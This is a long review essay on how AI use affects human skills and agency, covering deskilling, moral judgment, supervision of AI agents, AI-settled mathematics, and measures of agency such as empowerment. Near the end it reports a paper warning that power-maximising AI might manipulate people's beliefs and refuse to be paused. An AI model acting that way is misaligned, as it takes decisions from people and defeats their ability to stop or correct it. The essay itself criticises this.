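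People don't always give up a skill when a machine is plainly better at it. Millions of people run even though cars are faster, and professional Go players improved after programs overtook them. People tend to keep practising skills they enjoy or compete at, and to stop when they only want the result or when someone else is paying for it. An accountant who loves adding up columns will still use a spreadsheet, because her employer needs the accounts on time.

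The experiments on AI and skill are too short to show whether adults lose an ability permanently. Krook's best evidence is a study by Kunst of wages and employment in more than 160 countries. It links technological change since the 1950s to a sharp fall in the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Without those jobs, newcomers had nowhere to learn the trade, so the skill could disappear without any craftsman forgetting it. Serious loss seems more likely to happen this way than through individual forgetting.

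People may also lose agency because they are no longer allowed to use a skill they still have. Krook notes that the safety record of driverless cars has already led some people to ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. He imagines a car that won't take its passenger to her best friend's birthday party because the night is wet and the roads are dangerous. Even if she is a superb driver, she can't use that skill if the car doesn't let her drive.

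Krook's main analogy has the same feature. In a conservatorship, a court decides that someone can't manage her own affairs and appoints a guardian to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and during that time she still toured the world and performed complicated choreography. She kept her skills but lost control of her life, the reverse of what happened to the sailor. Krook infers from those thirteen years that humanity might take a long time to relearn what it had lost. But that was how long it took Spears to get a court to release her, and she didn't have to relearn anything first.

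Losing a skill can still lead to losing permission to use it. People who have forgotten how to drive are unlikely to fight for the right to drive. And if people were no longer competent to run their own lives, they would lose their best argument for being left alone, and a human or AI guardian would have a much stronger case for intervening.

The claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy is too strong if it covers every small loss, since anyone who takes a job or has a child gives up some control, often for good reasons. The claim is more believable if it covers only the total loss of autonomy. But in Krook's scenario, people reach that point through many small steps that each look sensible, and they can't work out which step to refuse just from knowing that the end result would be terrible.

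An existential risk is usually defined as a danger of extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. To count as one, a loss of skill would have to be nearly universal and more or less irreversible. That is hard to establish for skills alone, since books and teaching software would survive, and every generation of children already learns from scratch. The loss could last if people had no reason to relearn the skills or weren't allowed to, but then it would be permanent because they had lost control of society. Krook makes a good case that deskilling could deepen that loss of control and make it harder to reverse, but he doesn't show that deskilling would be an existential catastrophe by itself.

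### The skills that people have most reason to keep

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, recalls that gunpowder and the printing press put archers and scribes out of work. Few people today feel less free because they can't use a longbow. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, grants that people value skills for independence, pleasure and their ties to a tradition, but argues that the worry about deskilling is really about losing capacities we still need. He thinks most of the alarm disappears once we see this, but that depends on how many of the threatened capacities we still need.

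*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, objects to asking a language model whom to date or having it write one's first academic essay, but not to using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator. It draws this distinction because some skills make up people's autonomy, individually or together. The paper argues for protecting the general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills communities need to govern themselves democratically, and the capacities that AI can't simulate at all, in which it includes moral thinking and decisions based on values.

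It gives four arguments, which one can fill in roughly as follows:

- **Unhealthy dependence.** Someone who can't make decisions without a tool is at the mercy of whoever supplies it.
- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A burst of energy, for example from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, could knock out electronics over a wide area, leaving people with only the skills in their heads.
- **The value of autonomy.** Running one's own life is worth something even if somebody else would run it better.
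- **The right to an open future.** Adults shouldn't close off a child's options before she is old enough to choose among them.

The risk of a pulse is the weakest of these arguments, because it supports keeping the wrong skills. After a pulse, people would need to grow food and do sums on paper, yet the paper accepts calculators taking over arithmetic. The risk is a better reason to make sure that *some* people keep practical skills than to make everyone keep the fundamental ones. The open future is a stronger argument, particularly for schools. An adult who stops writing essays can judge the worth of the ability she is giving up, while a pupil who never learns to write one can't.

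The claim that AI can't simulate moral thinking is a risky basis for protecting people's moral judgment. Claude's users already ask it for moral verdicts and get them, and a list of things AI can't do may soon be out of date. A better reason is that even an excellent verdict from an AI wouldn't be a person's own unless she could see why it was right.

### Whether people can lose their moral skills

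Ess (2025), a philosopher at the University of Oslo, treats empathy, patience, courage and moral judgment as virtues, meaning abilities that people acquire and keep through practice, like playing an instrument. The most important is *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which Ess describes as the ability to judge what fits a situation and to correct those judgments. People can't learn this from a rulebook. They learn when honesty is cruel, for example, by sometimes being honest at the wrong moment and seeing what happens.

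Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which the opportunities to acquire a virtue disappear. The craft jobs in Kunst's study were a case of no-skilling. A moral example might be a teenager who has an assistant write every apology she makes.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a similar case before chatbots were common. According to Ess, her 2010 work showed how the design of social media threatened patience, perseverance and empathy, which people need to sustain long relationships and bring up children. Ess thinks these abilities have clearly declined since then, but he doesn't offer a measurement, and older people have long complained about the manners of the young. AI could even provide moral practice, for instance by letting a nervous manager rehearse telling someone that he is losing his job. Vallor and Ess do establish that moral skills need practice, and that an AI assistant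 can remove opportunities for it without anyone intending this.

Avigail Ferdman, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, writes that people need the capacity to will in order to develop all their other capacities. Someone who has lost the habit of persisting will therefore find it much harder to recover her other lost skills.

### Whether a tool can be part of a person's own ability

All of this assumes that a skill has to be in someone's head. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. On this view, known as the extended mind, the sailor with GPS still has the ability to navigate, but in a new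 form, and someone who took her GPS away would damage her abilities as well as her property.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply this thinking to AI. They point out that people have always used writing and numerals to take over mental work, and that this usually reorganised thinking rather than weakening it. They therefore object to "unstructured delegation" rather than to deskilling itself. In unstructured delegation, AI takes over the weighing and judging, and nobody works out what the human should do instead. They want assistants to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

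The reply works well for notebooks and calculators, but an AI assistant differs from Otto's notebook in two ways. Otto always has the notebook with him and its contents stay the same unless he changes them, whereas a company can alter an assistant overnight, raise its price or withdraw it. Otto also trusts his notebook automatically, which is reasonable because he accepted each entry when he wrote it. An assistant produces answers that its user has never considered, so trusting it automatically would be what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves recognise that generative AI is unlike earlier tools because it explains, compares and recommends, and they worry that it could weaken people's ability to evaluate anything independently.

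If an assistant were part of someone's mind, its maker's power over it would be more alarming, because the maker could change that person by changing the model. The extended-mind reply is therefore a good defence of tools that people control, but it is also a reason to demand more control over tools they don't.

### A test for telling the two losses apart

These arguments suggest two questions about any skill that AI might replace. Does a person need the skill to set her aims, check the AI, or take the task back? And is the AI dependable and under her control?

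If a person needs a skill to set her own aims, she loses agency when she loses the skill, however good the tool is. She can no longer choose for herself what the tool should do, and aims that someone else sets for her are not her own. If she needs the skill only to check the tool's work or to take the task back, how much agency she loses depends on the tool, since she will seldom need to check or take over from a dependable tool that she controls. Other people can also do the checking for her, as engineers do for everyone who crosses a bridge.

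| Skill | Needed to set aims? | Needed to check the tool or take the task back? | Dependable tool, under the person's control? | What its loss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating by the stars | No | Occasionally | Dependable, but a government runs it | A skill, if some people keep it |
| Arithmetic on paper | No, but estimating is | Estimating is usually enough | Yes | A skill |
| Writing a message to a partner | Often | Yes | No | Agency, if the AI also decides what to say |
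| Moral judgment | Yes | Yes | No | Agency and authenticity |
| Overseeing AI agents | Partly | Yes | Not yet | Agency, sometimes other people's too |

Sharma and colleagues' navigation example holds for individuals because somebody else keeps the skill in reserve. A navy can't rely on GPS alone, though a weekend sailor reasonably can. The American military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Hostile forces can also jam or fake the signal. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly for fear of such attacks.

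An adult loses little by forgetting long division, because a calculator gives the same answer every time, works without a network and belongs to its user. But she still needs to estimate well enough to notice when an answer is far off. If she is considering borrowing £200,000 at 5% interest to buy a house and types 0.5% by mistake, the calculator will show a year's interest as £1,000 instead of about £10,000. Unless she notices the error, she may try to buy one she can't afford.

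People often work out what they feel by trying to write it down, for example in a message to a partner. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes this as turning raw emotion into moral expression, and warns that people who leave it to a chatbot may lose practice in empathy as well as in writing. A woman who asks for a draft before she knows whether she is angry or frightened hands over part of the decision about what to say, along with the wording. A man who has decided to apologise, knows what for, and wants help with his spelling gives up nothing important.

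Sharma and colleagues found that users who had Claude write their romantic messages returned for 50 to 100 messages or more in one conversation and developed no ability to manage alone. Some people regretted sending Claude's drafts, which is a mildly hopeful sign, because a person needs some judgment left to feel that a message wasn't hers.

Moral judgment is the clearest case of a skill that people can't safely lose, because they need it to choose their aims and to check moral advice. They can still take advice, as they always have from priests, friends and novels, but relying on it becomes a problem when they can no longer tell good advice from bad. A more reliable adviser wouldn't entirely solve this problem. People who depended on one would do the right thing more often, but they couldn't say why it was right, and they would be helpless in any situation they hadn't asked about.

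### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, so companies and governments often promise that a human will supervise them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people supervising high-risk AI systems be able to interpret the output, watch for anomalies, and override or stop the system. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

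Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is happening. Yet the operator is supposed to take over when the machine fails, which tends to be when the task is hardest. An AI agent makes this harder by producing plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people start approving its requests without paying attention.

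Some of these failures involve no loss of skill. A tired supervisor who clicks "approve" may be able to spot the mistake the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer with enough time could drop these shortcuts. The problem is deeper for people who never learn to do the work they supervise, or who use an agent for work just outside their expertise, such as writing in an unfamiliar programming language, because more time wouldn't help them much.

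Krook has a related worry about office work, that people will lose the abilities to recall, understand and put together ideas if they practise only judging them. In a Microsoft survey, 319 people described 936 ways they had used generative AI, and their effort had shifted from producing material to checking and combining it. Judging something doesn't always require being able to do it. A poor cook can be a good restaurant critic because he can taste the food. But someone reviewing a thousand lines of code for a hidden security flaw can rely only on her understanding of code.

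Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers make agents pause at important moments and show supervisors clearly what is happening. Employers should rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practising the underlying work. These measures are sensible, but they take time, and people usually use agents to save time. Skipping them could also do harm beyond a single task, because developers train models on people's responses, and careless approvals may train later agents to treat bad work as acceptable.

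Supervision fails the sorting test badly because AI agents aren't dependable enough to go unchecked, and using them erodes the skill needed to check them. More dependable agents would reduce the need for constant checking, and AI systems can already check each other's work to some extent. But someone would still have to understand the task well enough to know whether the agents were doing what people wanted.

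### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows which part of the problem remains when checking an AI's work is no longer difficult. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth flow of a fluid such as water or air can break down into a singularity, where the equations for the flow stop making sense. The AI proved that it can. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

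Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians pursue solutions as a means to understanding. Famous problems used to serve as guides, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. The medallists fear that if answers arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will no longer pass ideas on in this way. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International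 Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action in June.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains how people can get an answer without understanding why it is true. A logical proof is a series of steps that a machine can verify, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could construct an enormously complicated proof without understanding something about why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the logical kind alone, so the paper calls OpenAI's result an answer but not yet a solution. The distinction is real, although this is an unusual use of "solution", since the AI did settle the question.

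By the sorting test, the main loss would be in setting aims. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack the crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. When outsiders bring a question to a mathematician, the answer to a different question would often help them more. A society that collected proofs without understanding them would therefore get worse at deciding what to prove next. Cohn adds that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, however good the teacher. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make the same point about skill in general. They say that people learn to prove theorems by trying, failing and revising, and that reading finished proofs is no substitute.

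The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by writing out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and subtracting each from the next, which gives 7, 19, 37 and 61. Doing the same to those numbers gives 12, 18 and 24, and once more gives 6 and 6. He discovered that repeating this subtraction on the *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later studied the subject at school he understood it far better than he otherwise would have.

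Gowers nevertheless refused to sign, as he explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is in crisis. But he thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell people at the second end, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. Their goal is to solve problems, and AI threatens that goal. His research group in Cambridge had studied how humans find proofs, partly so that computers could learn to do it, but language models learned to find proofs without the group's insights. The group lost one of its main reasons for the work, though Gowers still thinks the work is worth doing. This loss of purpose is painful, but it didn't make anyone in the group less able to think.

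His childhood story also gives some reason for optimism. He started with the case of cubes, which Leonhard Euler had settled about two centuries earlier. The boy didn't know that, so the existing proof didn't reduce what he learned. Students can still learn from problems that AI has solved, provided they don't look up the answers. Doctoral students are in a harder position because they normally have to prove something new.

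The most direct opposition comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematical understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of one, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He also says that working out longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that GPS now does it.

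Nguyen's example is almost the same as Sharma and colleagues', and it supports only part of his argument. Like the sailor, an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true loses nothing by getting it from a machine. But while the sailor can choose a destination without knowing how GPS works, a mathematician who doesn't understand her field is much less able to choose what to work on. Nguyen is right that no one has to understand everything, but someone has to understand the field well enough to choose its direction.

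M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who replied alongside Nguyen, agrees that understanding matters most but criticizes mathematicians for not acting as if it does. Universities have rewarded the number of papers for decades, so he finds it strange to complain that machines have become good at producing results. He also questions the assumption that AI will master proofs without making similar progress in the rest of mathematics. If AI learns to explain its proofs well, people could understand more than they do now. Cohn would reply that people would still have to do the work of learning, and will do it only if universities continue to pay for it.

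The declaration is a warning about training and incentives. It contains no evidence that mathematicians already understand less than they did, and a few months would be too short to find any. The situation is still recoverable because thousands of people can study what AI has proved, but the pace of new results makes this difficult. In early October OpenAI published a list of 700 results. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a satirical essay by a particle physicist, describes them as barely readable facts that nobody can understand. Mathematicians have often needed years to absorb a single major proof, so they will have to choose which of the 700 deserve the effort. If universities stopped training people to make that choice, AI or the companies that own it would make it for them.

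## How agency can be measured and priced

The sorting test for skills shows whether a person loses agency when they lose a skill, but not how much. The amount matters whenever AI offers something in return. The retired man's assistant gave him two years of good Saturdays but also a narrower life. To judge whether that was a good exchange, we would need to know how much agency he lost, how much better off he became, and how much agency is worth giving up for such a benefit. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several measures of agency, and experiments on what people will pay to make their own decisions seem to offer a way to value agency against other benefits.

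### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of things a person can choose from. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three assumptions about how much freedom different menus of options offer:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
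- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Anyone who accepts all three assumptions, each of which sounds harmless, has to rank menus purely by the number of options. In the example of the retired man's Saturdays, gardening alone ties with fishing alone, so "gardening or choir" ties with "fishing or choir" when the choir is added to both. The choir alone also ties with the cinema alone, so "fishing or choir" ties with "fishing or cinema" when fishing is added to both. Therefore "gardening or choir" ties with "fishing or cinema", although the two menus have nothing in common. The same reasoning works for menus of any size, and a menu with more options always ranks higher.

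Ten nearly identical options add little freedom, yet an assistant that suggests ten flower beds to weed scores higher than a friend who suggests fishing, singing or a film. This result comes from the third assumption, which implies that two equally free people remain equally free when both gain the same option. Suppose one traveller can only take the train and another can only take a blue car, so they are equally unfree. If both can now also take a red car, only the first gains much of a choice, but under the assumption they are still equally free.

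Economists have tried to fix the measure by ranking menus according to how different the options are, or by counting only the options that matter. Both fixes require someone to judge which differences are important, a judgment that counting was supposed to avoid. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce fifty versions of the same message in seconds. Pattanaik and Xu's result also only ranks menus, so it can't be used to tell whether going from two options to one is a bigger loss than going from eleven to ten, as most people would surely think.

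### What a person can actually do and be

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are, so three dreadful options would count as the same amount of freedom as three wonderful ones. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be. Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Possessions don't measure capability either, because owning a bicycle doesn't help someone get around if they can't ride it.

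By this standard, a free AI legal adviser does a lot for a tenant who can understand its advice and take a day off work for the hearing, and much less for one who can't. The approach also includes a loss that a count of activities would leave out. The retired man can still go fishing, but he can't easily go with his friends now that they've stopped calling.

Sen left public discussion to decide which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, relationships with others, control over one's environment, and practical reason, which is the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan one's own accordingly. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If an AI assistant made people healthier but left them unable to plan their lives, she wouldn't accept the better health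 as compensation. Her view therefore implies that there is no single exchange rate between agency and welfare, at least for severe losses.

This is the fullest of the candidate accounts of agency, and the hardest to quantify. Researchers can observe what people do but rarely what they could have done. Asking people is of limited help, because a man who has let an assistant write all his letters for five years may not know whether he could still write one.

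### Control measured in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that depends on the effects of a person's actions. They called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors detect later. Channel capacity is the engineer's term for the most information a line can carry. Here the actions are the messages, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end:

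Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much someone learns about the action by seeing the state. The maximum is over all the ways a person could choose her actions, so empowerment measures how much she could influence the later state, whether or not she does.

Suppose a woman has four buttons, each of which is certain to turn on a different light. Anyone who sees the light knows which button she pressed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If someone rewires two of the buttons to the same light, only three results remain, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, even though she still has four buttons. If every button turns on the same light, her empowerment is zero.

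The number of bits also depends on how reliably the buttons work. With two buttons that always work, she has 1 bit. If each turns on the wrong light 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits, and if the lights come on at random, she has none.

Empowerment improves on counting options because choices that lead to the same outcome don't raise the score. But it counts a red car and a blue car as two outcomes if anyone can tell them apart, so the score depends on how finely the researcher distinguishes outcomes. It also doesn't measure what people want. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

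*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment leaves her worse off. She might have any of four goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for three steps. One set is seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step she can flip a switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other set lets her reach whichever goal she has. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches and blocks all her goals.

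Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people's actions have the effects they intend. Suppose a machine offers tea and coffee and delivers the right drink 90% of the time. If someone swaps the buttons, people who don't know about the swap get the wrong drink 90% of the time, but their empowerment stays the same because each button still has a distinct effect. The measure is fair for a customer who works out the swap and presses the other button, but it greatly overstates the agency of someone who relies on a system she doesn't understand, as most users of AI do.

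The remedy is to put goals into the measure. Heitzig and Potham's version, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, is close to a mathematical form of Sen's idea. For each goal a person might have, it takes C, the chance that she would achieve it if she tried, and combines the chances as follows:

Power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success. If ζ is 2, one goal she is certain to achieve gives log₂ 1 = 0, while two goals with a 50% chance each together give log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1. The board of useless switches gets the lowest possible score because every C is zero. In 1,000 randomly generated environments without useless switches or crossed wires, rankings by empowerment and by a score based on achieving goals agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58.

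This seems the best of the mathematical measures for judging AI systems. But someone has to supply the list of goals and a model of how people would pursue them, and an AI that relied on the list would have no reason to protect a goal that wasn't on it.

### AI trained to empower people

Empowerment appeals to developers because an assistant can increase it without knowing what its user wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues used it to train programming assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on what comes next, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. They cut existing programs at random points, had a language model estimate the probability of the code that followed, and trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch whose probability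 stayed above a threshold.

In simulations where another language model played the programmer, this training method nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with a more ordinary one. Eighteen people then used two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which, and 14 preferred the new one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

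But the other assistant had no special training, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long (82 characters versus 44), so people may simply have liked shorter ones. The threshold in the human study was also loose, at a probability of about 6%, so this assistant sometimes went well beyond the obvious. People's approval is weak evidence that they kept control, because Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

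Finishing predictable text makes sense for code, but predictable words can be important. In a message to a partner, "I'm sorry" may be the easiest phrase to predict and also the one a person most needs to write themselves.

Ellis and colleagues used a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the information in the actions people take. When the retired man divided his Saturdays evenly among four activities, he had 2 bits on either measure. Now that he always gardens, his effective empowerment is zero, while his empowerment in the original sense is still 2 bits if all four activities remain open to him. Effective empowerment therefore reflects a narrowing that the original measure doesn't. But it is also zero for someone who always keeps her promises, because it is higher when people's actions are less predictable.

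An assistant that empowers its user may disempower someone else. Sharma and colleagues named this as a subject for future research, and Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied it in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They simulated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had lower effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

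| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The worst result came from assistants that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do so, because they already modeled the bystander's movements as random.

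These figures measure how often bystanders lost some control, not how much they lost. They also depend on comparing the assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. It would not have counted if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing.

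The researchers also trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But users achieved significantly fewer of their own goals. An assistant trained this way is less useful to the person who pays for it, so companies may be slow to offer one.

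An AI whose objective includes everyone's power could still take decisions away from people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems manage human power over the long term, and expects such systems to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. It also warns that they might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause them, and shift power from one person to another. It leaves open whether these effects would be undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased total human power. But an AI that deceives people to empower them has taken over a decision that was theirs to make, and a measure of total human power does not count that loss.

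### What people will pay to decide for themselves

If people value making their own decisions, they should be willing to give up money to do so. But people may also keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would, which makes this value hard to isolate in experiments.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate the two motives. One participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project that affected her earnings and those of another participant, the agent. Whoever chose the project also decided how much costly effort to put into making it succeed. The principal could hand the decision to the agent, and she stated the minimum effort he would have to make for her to do so. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

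Whether a participant kept the decision or gave it up, she faced a gamble with known chances and payoffs. The researchers later offered her the same two gambles with nothing left to decide, and measured the guaranteed sum she considered each to be worth. If she cared only about the results, the two sums should have been equal. But on average, the gamble that came from giving up the decision was worth about 17% more, so participants had demanded a better gamble as compensation for not deciding themselves.

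*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler design. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions and estimated how likely they and an anonymous partner were to answer each one correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got one of their own questions right and a bet that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. Someone who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% would expect $10 from betting on herself and $11 from betting on him, so betting on herself would cost her a dollar on average.

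Because the researchers knew what each person believed, they could distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. People who wanted only to maximise their expected earnings would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. The participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets for control. In an earlier version of the paper by Owens and colleagues, the most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred *not* to have control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found that a majority valued choosing for its own sake but a substantial minority disliked it. An average premium therefore describes few people well, and someone who is paid to give up a decision may have preferred to give it up anyway.

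The closest counterpart with AI is *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025). In two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants could hand decisions to an AI or to a person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegate performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests that reluctance to use AI comes less from distrust of machines than from a general wish to decide for oneself. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) also found more demand for delegating a moral decision to AI than to another person, in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. People may find it easier to give up control to an AI because no other person gains it.

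People want to decide for themselves more in some situations than in others. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised expected winnings. Clearly fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found that people delegated pricing decisions significantly more often when they could override the algorithm. Much of what people want to keep may be the right to make the final decision. That right is easy to grant formally, but it is worth less if people stop checking what the algorithm does.

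### Why a price cannot settle what agency is worth

We can't infer the value of choosing one's own spouse from a premium of 8% to 17% on a small laboratory bet. The amount people will pay also depends on how much money they have, so pricing agency this way would put a lower value on a poor person's agency than on a rich person's. Prices also leave out how one person's decision harms other people. If workers each trade a little influence for a convenient assistant, each trade may be reasonable on its own, but together the trades bring about the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

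The most serious difficulty is that AI can change the price people put on their agency. Suppose that before the retired man ever used an assistant, he would have given up £10 a week to plan his own Saturdays, and that two years later he would give up only £1. If the assistant's advice is worth £5 a week to him, letting it plan his Saturdays is a good bargain only at the later price. He may have learned that planning was never much fun, become worse at it, or stopped wanting what he no longer has. The price is £1 in all three cases, so a company that made its users dependent could cite it as proof that they had lost almost nothing.

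Early signs suggest that delegation can have this kind of effect. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes research on social dilemmas, where each person's interest conflicts with the group's. Participants kept full control over their AI agents by setting the rules, goals or prompts, but delegating itself still appeared to change their preferences or how they would act. Nobody has shown that an assistant lowers the price people put on their own agency over several years, but an experiment that measured the price only once couldn't detect such a decline.

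Measures based on options and control avoid this problem because they don't depend on how much people currently value choosing, but they don't measure authenticity. The man whom an assistant talked into valuing growth above everything would score high on them, because he ran his campaign to clear a forest so well. Buijsman and colleagues treat the ability to form genuine values and the competence to make informed judgments as separate parts of autonomy, and his case shows why one can't substitute for the other.

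Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems with two statistics: how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and how often they would have achieved a goal by chance. These statistics would reveal an assistant that ignored its users, but an assistant would improve its results by talking people into easier goals.

Researchers could look for authenticity with Colburn's test, by telling people what had influenced a preference and seeing whether they kept it. They could ask the retired man what planning his own Saturdays is worth to him at three points: before he has an assistant, after two years of using one, and after they explain how its suggestions have shaped his habits. They could also compare his answers with those of people who never had an assistant. These comparisons would be much more informative than a single price. If his answers still differed, someone would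 have to decide which to believe, and none of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules could solve that problem.

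## How to compare losses when facts and values are uncertain

People have to decide how much to hand over to AI before they know how well it will serve them, and while they still disagree about how much agency is worth. Better evidence would settle some factual questions, but two people who agreed on what the retired man gained and lost could still disagree about whether two years of good Saturdays made up for the loss.

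### Four ways to value a loss of agency

Economists often describe how well someone's life is going with a welfare function, a formula that turns her circumstances into a single number. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes this number depend on autonomy as well as goods:

Welfare of person i = Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s)

Here x is the goods and services she has, r is her rights to decide things for herself, and s is the state of public institutions, such as liability law and checks on AI systems. Perrier includes autonomy because people value it for its own sake and because a person benefits less from satisfying a desire that someone else planted in her than from satisfying one she formed herself.

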